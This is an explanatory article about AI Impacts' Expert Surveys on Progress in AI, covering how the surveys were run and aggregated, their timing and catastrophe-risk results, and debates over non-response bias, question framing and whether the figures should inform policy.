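# AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers as evidence for decisions

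## AI Impacts and how its surveys work

AI Impacts, a small research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, it asked people who had recently published at leading AI venues when machines would reach various milestones, from folding laundry to doing every human job, and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity. The best-known finding is that the median respondent puts a 5% chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction. Journalists and policymakers often quote that figure. Much of the argument over whether it deserves any weight is about how AI Impacts asked its questions and combined the answers.

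### The organisation and its funders

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, and Paul Christiano, who later moved to the Alignment Research Center, founded AI Impacts in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by structured argument, then narrowed its focus to AI. By 2023 it was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and described its aim as answering "decision relevant questions" about the future of AI. A question is decision-relevant if different plausible answers would lead someone to make different choices.

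Grace (2015), in *The AI Impacts Blog*, explained the reasoning behind the project when it was a few months old. Grace argued that the details of how human-level AI arrives matter a great deal, because having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy, as is a transition that lasts a week from one that lasts a decade. Grace also thought that existing data could improve people's guesses about those details. For example, researchers could track progress in the subfields of AI or estimate how much hardware is equivalent to a human brain. Asking AI researchers what they expect was one of the project's several lines of work.

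Most of AI Impacts' money has come from funders interested in AI risk. In *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, Kumar (2016) recorded an early grant recommendation of $49,310 for the Future of Life Institute. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given AI Impacts more than $450,000, Open Philanthropy had given it more than $180,000, and Effective Altruism Funds had added $75,000. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Much of what AI Impacts raises for a survey goes to respondents, who received $50 each in 2023, or roughly $100,000 in total.

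### The four waves

The 2016 survey went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Grace and four co-authors published the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018. Later surveys have reused nearly all of the 2016 questions, including some about tasks that AI had arguably mastered by then, so that answers can be compared across surveys.

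The second wave ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022, six years after the first. AI Impacts had collected the email addresses of people who published at the same two conferences in 2021, but it split the list evenly with another survey team, so it wrote to a randomly chosen half. It got 738 responses.

The 2023 wave was about four times as large. It ran from 5 to 24 October, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, and added authors from the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. This time AI Impacts tried to reach every author, and 2,778 responded, making it the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. Grace, Stewart and colleagues posted the results as a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in January 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version under the same title in October 2025, and it also covers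 the 2022 wave.

The 2023 survey appears to be the latest wave with published results. When AlexChalk asked on a forum in July 2025 for newer surveys of this kind (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Grace again described them as coming soon that October, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. AI Impacts had posted none of them on its blog by the start of January 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature from that April, takes its ESPAI dates from 2022 and 2023.

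### From the invitation to the answers

The 2023 survey is the best documented, and the others worked in much the same way. Grace and colleagues began with about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They sent a short announcement, then an invitation. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, to give people little chance to opt in or out based on their opinions. However, it linked to earlier surveys and included some of the organisers' names and affiliations.

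The team decided to pay participants after a small experiment. It offered 5% of the list $50, or a charitable donation of the same amount, and offered another 5% nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including those it had first asked to take part for free. It then sent at least four reminders. About 15% of the people with working addresses took part, and the team estimated that the survey took them a median of 16 minutes.

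To cover many topics while keeping the survey short, AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so no one answers the whole questionnaire. The 2023 survey asked each person about four of 39 specific tasks, which gave around 250 estimates per task. The number of answers to a question is therefore usually far below the survey's total of 2,778 respondents. The main question about human-level AI got 1,714 answers, and the question about automating all jobs got 774.

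On catastrophe, AI Impacts first asks every respondent to suppose that human-level AI will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent then answers one of three more direct questions. The first is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second is how likely human inability to control advanced AI systems is to cause that outcome. The third is the same as the first, but limited to the next 100 years.

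### Two definitions of human-level AI

AI Impacts asks about the arrival of human-level AI in two ways. One uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption and to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. It also asks them to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do the work counts even if no one uses it.

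Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition again leaves out work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and again concerns whether automation is feasible, not whether it is adopted. Respondents first estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) will be automatable. They then name an existing occupation that they think will be among the last to become automatable and give a date for it, before giving one for all occupations. These questions don't include the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted.

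The two definitions sound nearly equivalent, but the dates people give for them lie decades apart.

Every timing question also comes in two formats, and each respondent is randomly assigned, with equal probability, to one of them for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they estimate the probability that it will be feasible by given dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years from now. For HLMI the last date is 40 years away instead of 50, because AI Impacts kept a mistake from an earlier survey so that results would stay comparable.

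### From three points to one curve

Either way, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a report for AI Impacts, divides the analysis into fitting a continuous curve to each respondent's answers and then combining the curves.

The team first cleans the answers. In 2023 it dropped 555 of 17,793 answers because they gave a milestone a lower probability by a later date, such as 50% within ten years and 30% within twenty. This is impossible, since the chance that something has already happened cannot fall as time passes. When a respondent typed "2033" in a box meant for a number of years, the team read it as 10. It kept answers such as "never" and recorded them as 100 million years.

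The curve that AI Impacts fits is the gamma distribution, a standard choice for waiting times. It starts at zero, never goes negative and can have a long tail to the right. Two numbers determine it, a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$, and the probability that the milestone has arrived within $t$ years is

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}\int_0^t x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

where $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability come to 1. Take an invented respondent who gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years yields about 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates. That is close but not exact, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot in general pass through three points. What the fit buys is a probability for every other year as well, including years the respondent never considered.

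The second step is a plain average. For each year, AI Impacts takes the probability on every respondent's curve and computes the mean:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The aggregate forecast is the average of the respondents' probability curves, and the "50% year" in the headlines is the year when that average reaches 50%. This can differ from the median of the respondents' own 50% years. Suppose three people's curves are at 80%, 50% and 5% twenty years from now. The median 50% year is then twenty years away, but the average probability is 45%, so the aggregate forecast reaches 50% somewhat later. A person who answers "never" adds close to zero at every date, which lowers the average.

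Respondents from both formats go into the same average. The published dates for HLMI and FAOL therefore blend the two.

### Headline results

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

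For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues give the year with a 50% chance of FAOL as 2138 in their results table and 2136 in the text. In the aggregate forecasts, the year with a 10% chance of HLMI was 2025 in the first survey, 2029 in the second and 2027 in the third. For FAOL, it was 2036, 2050 and 2037.

Forecasts for the nearer milestones moved less. In 2023 respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. "Feasible" means that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year if it chose to. The list included building a payment-processing website from scratch and producing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by Taylor Swift. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 got earlier dates in 2023 and 11 got later ones, for an average shift of one year. But 15 of the 18 original tasks were expected later in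 the 2023 survey than in the 2016 one.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought HLMI's long-run impact was more likely to be good than bad, and 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who leaned optimistic, 48% also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, while the median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. Answers to more direct questions in 2023 were similar, with a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment from AI in general, 5% for the same outcome within 100 years, and 10% for the question about loss of control.

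AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven possible harms deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Another question asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. 35% chose something slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 39% something faster.

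The last row of the table uses the survey's broad definition of AI safety research, which covers any AI-related work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than at improving their capabilities. The examples included making algorithms easier for humans to interpret, policy research on how the public can benefit most from AI, and work on long-term existential risks. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example about reducing bias in AI models, but it made no significant difference to their answers.

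## The case for asking AI researchers

Grace's argument for the surveys begins with policymakers. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology has to guess how large the benefits and harms will be, even if nobody writes the guess down. Grace therefore called policy decisions "big bets on guesses about the future" in the FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025. Grace would rather use a trustworthy quantitative model if one exists. Without one, Grace thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is making the decision.

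Grace's other reason for surveying AI researchers holds even if they are bad at forecasting. People have often said or assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about it causing a catastrophe. If that were true, the public would have good reason to relax. A survey can test this claim because it is about what researchers think. More than half of the 2023 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim.

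Researchers don't necessarily share the public's fears. When Grace and colleagues surveyed them in 2023, 55% of the 671 respondents to one question said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research.

In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 podcast interview, Filan asked why anyone should run such a survey. One reason Grace gave was "creating common knowledge", so that researchers would learn what their colleagues think. Researchers may misjudge this now. In 2023 only 10% said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will arrive, although their dates were spread across many decades. Grace also wanted people who say that drastic change from AI "isn't a crazy idea" to be able to cite a large survey, instead of a blog post listing a few researchers who agreed.

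### How much weight Grace puts on the answers

Grace considers the forecast dates themselves weak evidence. In *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview published two years after the first survey, Grace called direct questions about when advanced AI will arrive "probably pretty uninformative". Grace said the answers were "a small amount of evidence" and that nobody should take them as a main guess. AI Impacts had designed the questionnaire to take about twelve minutes, and Grace thought respondents were probably barely thinking about their answers. Grace also called the survey "kind of a weird thing for AI Impacts to do", because the organisation mostly studied trends such as the falling price of computing.

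Even a little evidence can rule some things out. Grace expected researchers to notice if human-level AI were about to arrive, though not to know which year it would arrive. If nearly all of them say it is fifty years away, that is some evidence against it arriving in three.

Grace trusts researchers more on whether a given risk is realistic for the technology they build. For one such risk, respondents read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. This is decent evidence that specialists recognise the problem, but much weaker evidence that they think it urgent.

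Grace's position had hardly changed by 2025. In its FAQ, AI Impacts describes the forecasts as rough estimates and says that they are often a reason for urgent, dedicated analysis of the issues more than for acting on the exact numbers.

### When an answer changes a decision

In the 2018 interview, Grace compared the situation to walking down a dark tunnel with something dangerous in it, which might be a dragon or a giant pit. A little light is worth having because the two call for different preparations. Grace told Filan that if AI is likely to improve itself very quickly once it reaches human level, people may need to prepare in advance for whatever they want to happen afterwards. If progress is slow, other projects make more sense. Grace also suggested to Wiblin and Harris that some technical safety research may be a poor use of effort today if advanced AI is a long way off.

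The surveys don't always give planners a clear answer. In both 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers whether the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct, and the median answer was "about even chance". That is a reason for a planner not to ignore either possibility, but it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

An invented example shows how demanding AI Impacts' standard of decision-relevance is. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. An official who is sure that the chance is between 5% and 10% should buy the precaution now, and a survey that settles whether the figure is 5% or 10% can't change that decision. The survey would matter if the precaution cost $7 billion, which is worth spending at 10% but not at 5%.

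An official who starts out believing that the chance is 0.1% wouldn't buy even the cheap precaution. A survey reporting 5% could change that if the official trusts it enough. If the official gives the survey a fifth of the weight and their own view the rest, the new estimate is about 1.1%, which is just enough to justify the precaution. If they give the survey a tenth of the weight, the estimate is about 0.6%, and they still wouldn't buy it. So the 5% figure is most useful to people who started out thinking the risk negligible, and even then only if they give it enough weight.

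In 2021, Grace described a 5% chance that a field's work ends in something like extinction as "pretty wild", and as stronger support than expected for doing something about the risk. Filan pointed out that respondents also gave a high probability to extremely good outcomes. Grace agreed, but thought that a wide spread between the best and worst results was itself a reason to try to steer towards the good ones.

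### Do the respondents represent the field?

The weight the answers deserve depends partly on who gave them. AI Impacts got responses from 17% of the researchers it contacted in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues compare these rates with an analysis of 199 surveys from 2003, which found a median response rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a 4% response rate.

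Although the 2023 survey's 15% response rate is normal, it may still be too low. When AI Impacts announced the results on the EA Forum, one commenter objected that leading medical journals expect response rates of at least 60% in the surveys they publish, and that nobody can rule out non-response bias at 15%. The commenter suggested inviting fewer people and paying them more. Grace replied that offering $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate. Still, the FAQ lists paying some respondents much more as a way to measure the bias better.

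Of the people who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished it, up from 73% in 2022. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried, the true median would be at about the 47th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, where the answer is still 5%. In the same worst case for 2022, the true median would be at about the 32nd percentile, so the 2022 results depend more on the assumption that people left for reasons unrelated to how worried they were.

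Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from the 2023 survey, to see which kinds of researchers had not taken part.

| Group | How often they took part | How their answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same 5% median for extinction or severe disempowerment as academics |
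| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| Authors with 1,000 or more citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee | Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier and gave a 10% median for extinction or severe disempowerment |

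None of these gaps could change the headline number much. Women make up only about a tenth of either sample, and more responses from Asia would probably have made the results more worrying.

Opinion is harder to check than job or gender, because nobody knows what the non-respondents think. But it is possible to work out how strong a bias would have to be. Suppose that a share $x$ of all researchers holds some opinion, and that they are $r$ times as likely to respond as everyone else. Their share of the respondents is then

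$$s=\frac{rx}{rx+1-x}$$

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as others, the true share would be just under half and the true median would fall below 5%. A bias of that size is plausible, since some of the demographic gaps are larger. If they were three times as likely to respond, the true share would still be nearly a third. A fairly small bias could therefore change the median, but even a very large one would leave intact the finding that many researchers see a serious risk.

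There are reasons to doubt that the tilt is large. Another commenter on the forum argued that even a twofold effect would be surprising, because the invitation didn't mention risk. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could be committed safety researchers. The best evidence is that the median for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% among those who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject, the same as for all respondents. It was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal".

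Someone who can't remember thinking about a topic is unlikely to take a survey to raise the alarm about it, so enthusiasts can't be keeping the median at 5%. Sceptics may still have stayed away, though. A researcher who had thought little about the subject because it seemed silly might well have ignored the invitation, and would then be missing from the low-thought group too.

### Refusals, missing venues and funders

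At least one prominent sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to having to assume that HLMI will one day exist.

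It is fair to object to the question that tells respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. A researcher who thinks HLMI will probably never arrive could answer 5% to that question and still believe that the overall risk is far lower. However, the three more direct questions about extinction or disempowerment don't tell respondents to assume HLMI, and their median answers were no lower.

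AI Impacts has little evidence about how many people refuse on principle. In 2023, 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned human extinction. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't responded. Twelve did, and two of them said they feared consequences of this kind of research, such as drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Grace guesses that such objections might account for about 10% of non-respondents, but thinks even that is unlikely.

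The problem is older than AI Impacts' surveys. Müller and Bostrom polled several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) that a keynote speaker at an AI conference refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". They then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents by personal email and got three more replies. All three expected HLMI earlier than the average for their group. This doesn't support the idea that non-respondents expected it later, but three replies are too few to show much.

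Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that busy people like her would be missing and junior ones over-represented. The citation figures show she was right about who responds, but seniority made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with over 10,000 citations, 56% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and among those with twenty or more years in their field, 48% did.

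Mitchell also complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts leaves out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, and researchers publishing there held much the same views as those publishing at the original two. But all six venues publish mainly technical work, so the results can't show what researchers who specialize in AI's social effects would say.

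Other critics point out that several of AI Impacts' funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources for the greatest possible benefit and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace replies in the FAQ that funding for this work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias if that meant owing a funder biased results. In 2022 Grace also tried invitations with different logos or no logo and saw no clear effect on the response rate.

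This guards against bribery better than against bias from the surveyors' own beliefs. Grace told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that humans would more likely than not lose control in the long run without work to align AI with human values, and someone who believes that would ask about extinction without being paid to. Openness is a better safeguard. Grace and colleagues registered the 2023 survey and its analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so readers can redo the calculations. A different team, including two of Grace's co-authors on the 2016 survey paper, surveyed 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019 about HLMI's long-run effects. The median probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" effects was 2%.

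## The case that the answers are too unstable to guide decisions

Even a perfectly representative sample is a poor guide if the same people would have given very different answers to a slightly different question. This is a serious problem for forecasts of timing. In the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years among respondents who got the fixed-probabilities framing, and after 34 years among those who got the fixed-years framing. AI Impacts assigned the framings at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions. Grace and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) also found it in the separate 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

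### The raw answers

Curve-fitting isn't to blame, because the gap is already there in the numbers that respondents typed in. Adamczewski gives the median answers for 2023:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
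| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

AI Impacts asked some researchers how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving, and the median answer was 20 years. It asked others how likely HLMI was within a fixed number of years. Their median answer was 30% for 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. If the two groups' answers were consistent, the second group's median for 20 years would also have been 50%.

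The effect also appears for nearer milestones. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that the job of retail salesperson would be automated by 2043. In the other format, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or an earlier date for when the chance would reach 50%.

Changing the definition matters even more than changing the format. The aggregate forecast for FAOL reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI, although machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job too. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so respondents who expect a war or a collapse in research could give a later date for FAOL without contradicting themselves. Such fears seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. The order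 of the questions may matter more. Just before respondents date FAOL, they have to think of an occupation that will be among the last to be automated, which probably brings the hardest cases to mind.

The same inconsistency appears elsewhere in the 2023 results. Respondents expected the work of surgeons and AI researchers to become automatable later than HLMI, even though HLMI by definition includes all of that work.

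One result weakly favours the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then projected the same pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the survey's 24 years for HLMI and far from its 93 for FAOL. But as Grace and colleagues point out, it is unclear what share of research areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

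### One estimate or none?

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and pools the answers, giving each equal weight. The combined estimate is a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations will be automatable by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The estimate also uses the median of respondents' curves instead of the mean, but Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement.

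The case for pooling is partly practical. Adamczewski thinks one headline number will spread whatever AI Impacts does, and that publishing two lets readers choose the one that suits them. A purist could object that there is nothing to pool, because an opinion that depends this much on wording is "undefined or unstable". Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers to get its published dates of 2047 and 2116, so anyone who rejects pooling on principle has to reject those dates too.

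That is a fair reply to someone who accepts the published dates, but it gives a sceptic no reason to accept any of them. Averaging many guesses works when their errors partly cancel. Here the wording shifts a whole group's answers in the same direction, and nobody knows which wording produces the larger error. The 2073 date falls between the published answers of 2047 and 2116, but there is no particular reason to expect the truth to lie between them.

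Respondents also disagree widely on the same question. Adamczewski found that estimates of the chance of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so an average describes few people's views. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%, a range that is more useful to a planner than the 2073 date.

### Changes between surveys

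Forecasts should move when there is news, and ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between those surveys, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. This was probably a real change of opinion. Grace and colleagues found the change statistically significant among respondents who got the fixed-probabilities format. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. So the surveys may be able to show that researchers have changed their minds, even if they can't establish what date researchers expect.

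Other movements are harder to explain as responses to news. The date for FAOL moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023, while HLMI had an earlier one. This combination is odd, though not strictly a contradiction, since HLMI depends on whichever tasks take longest.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite trend in 2019, when 13 of the same 18 tasks had earlier dates than in 2016. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. They asked a stricter question than AI Impacts, which asks only when a milestone would be feasible, while they asked when it would be achieved and made public. They also combined the forecasts differently, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between the surveys reflects a change of opinion.

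The overall forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2019, even though the 2019 question set a lower bar. New respondents in 2019 put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2060, against 2058 when the team reanalysed the 2016 answers by the same method. The 2019 question required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, while the 2016 question required every task. An easier milestone should have an earlier date, so respondents may not have paid much attention to the definition.

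Zhang and colleagues also asked all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey the original HLMI question again, and could match 49 usable replies to the same people's earlier answers. This group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, so they put HLMI 46 years away in 2016 and 57 years away in 2019. With so few people, the shift wasn't statistically significant, so it isn't good evidence that researchers had become more sceptical. But many individuals could still have changed their minds even if the average stayed steady.

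### Is the 5% any steadier?

The answers about catastrophe vary much less. The four wordings in 2023 produced medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged only from 38% to 51%.

Some of this consistency is suspicious, though. The 10% median was for extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from human inability to control AI, while the median for AI causing such an outcome in any way was 5%. The first can't be more likely than the second, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. The median was also 5% when the question was limited to the next 100 years. Perhaps many people write 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about", and would write it for a range of risks.

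Karger and colleagues, in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), found that estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. They asked a sample of American college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

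If AI researchers were anywhere near as suggestible, the 5% would mean almost nothing. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they are. A respondent who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents wrote 10% or more, which would be a strange way to express a tiny number. People who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had presumably come across other rare events, gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. Grace also notes that, as far as she knows, the effect has been seen only once, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable.

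The last point is a good one because the follow-up changed both the examples and the format. A list of very rare events could lower answers, just as a percentage scale could raise them. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the next stage of the same research, describes errors in both directions, with people usually treating a tiny probability as zero but greatly overestimating it when asked to think about it.

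Grace's other arguments show that respondents who write 5% don't mean one in a million, but not that they had a settled probability before anyone asked. AI Impacts could test whether they did by giving the lightning example and the "1 in X" format to a random half of its next sample.

Answers also look different when the question is open-ended. Karanam, of University College London, describes a 2025 survey in which over 4,000 AI researchers answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Another 4% mentioned alignment and control, meaning whether AI will act in line with human values and stay under human control.

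This is consistent with the 5% median, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation. Misinformation is also the harm that AI Impacts' own respondents most often said deserved concern. One researcher sorted the answers by hand, so the exact shares depend on that person's judgement. The answers still suggest that few researchers think first of catastrophe until a questionnaire mentions it.

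### Guesses without an analysis

Some critics object more to the lack of reasoning behind the numbers than to their inconsistency. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encourages "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing careful risk analysis, and noted that nobody asked them to justify their predictions. He would rather fund research that assesses each risk in detail.

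Grace replies that it still matters whether researchers are concerned. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answer a risk estimate. A structural engineer who says a bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing can show the calculation, but a respondent who spends a quarter of an hour on dozens of topics has nothing comparable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the objection further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened. An astronomer can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids, but no such theory covers technological progress and how governments respond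 to it. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which varies hugely. In Karger and colleagues' study, AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave 0.38%, and months of debate between the two groups changed few minds.

A good track record can sometimes justify trusting a forecast that comes without an explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't do so for very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk without their track record revealing it.

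They also think that a government owes an explanation to the people whose freedom it restricts, and that a 5% figure from a survey doesn't count as an explanation. In their view, policymakers should ignore aggregate numbers from surveys of researchers.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities makes it possible to hold people to account for them, and that probabilities can be used alongside tools such as scenario planning. Accountability is a strong argument for forecasts that come due within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, but a weak one for forecasts of extinction.

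A reader made a better reply in a comment under the essay, which was that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about that. Their argument is a good reason not to put the 5% into a cost-benefit calculation as though someone had measured it, but it doesn't justify using zero instead.

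### How the forecasts have turned out

Forecasts of AI's abilities can at least be compared with events, and the clearest miss so far is in mathematics. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when an AI system, given a list of famous unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, would be able to "solve one without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues' chart puts the 50% date later than the one for HLMI, which was 2047.

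AI has since solved several problems of this kind. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. The milestone also requires the system to work without further human input, so whether each proof counts depends on how much people steered the work. The closest fit is a paper Anthropic posted on 2 December that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers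 confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

AI Impacts also asked when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. This related milestone is harder to judge because it includes coming up with the theorems, so solving famous problems that people had already posed doesn't show that AI has reached it.

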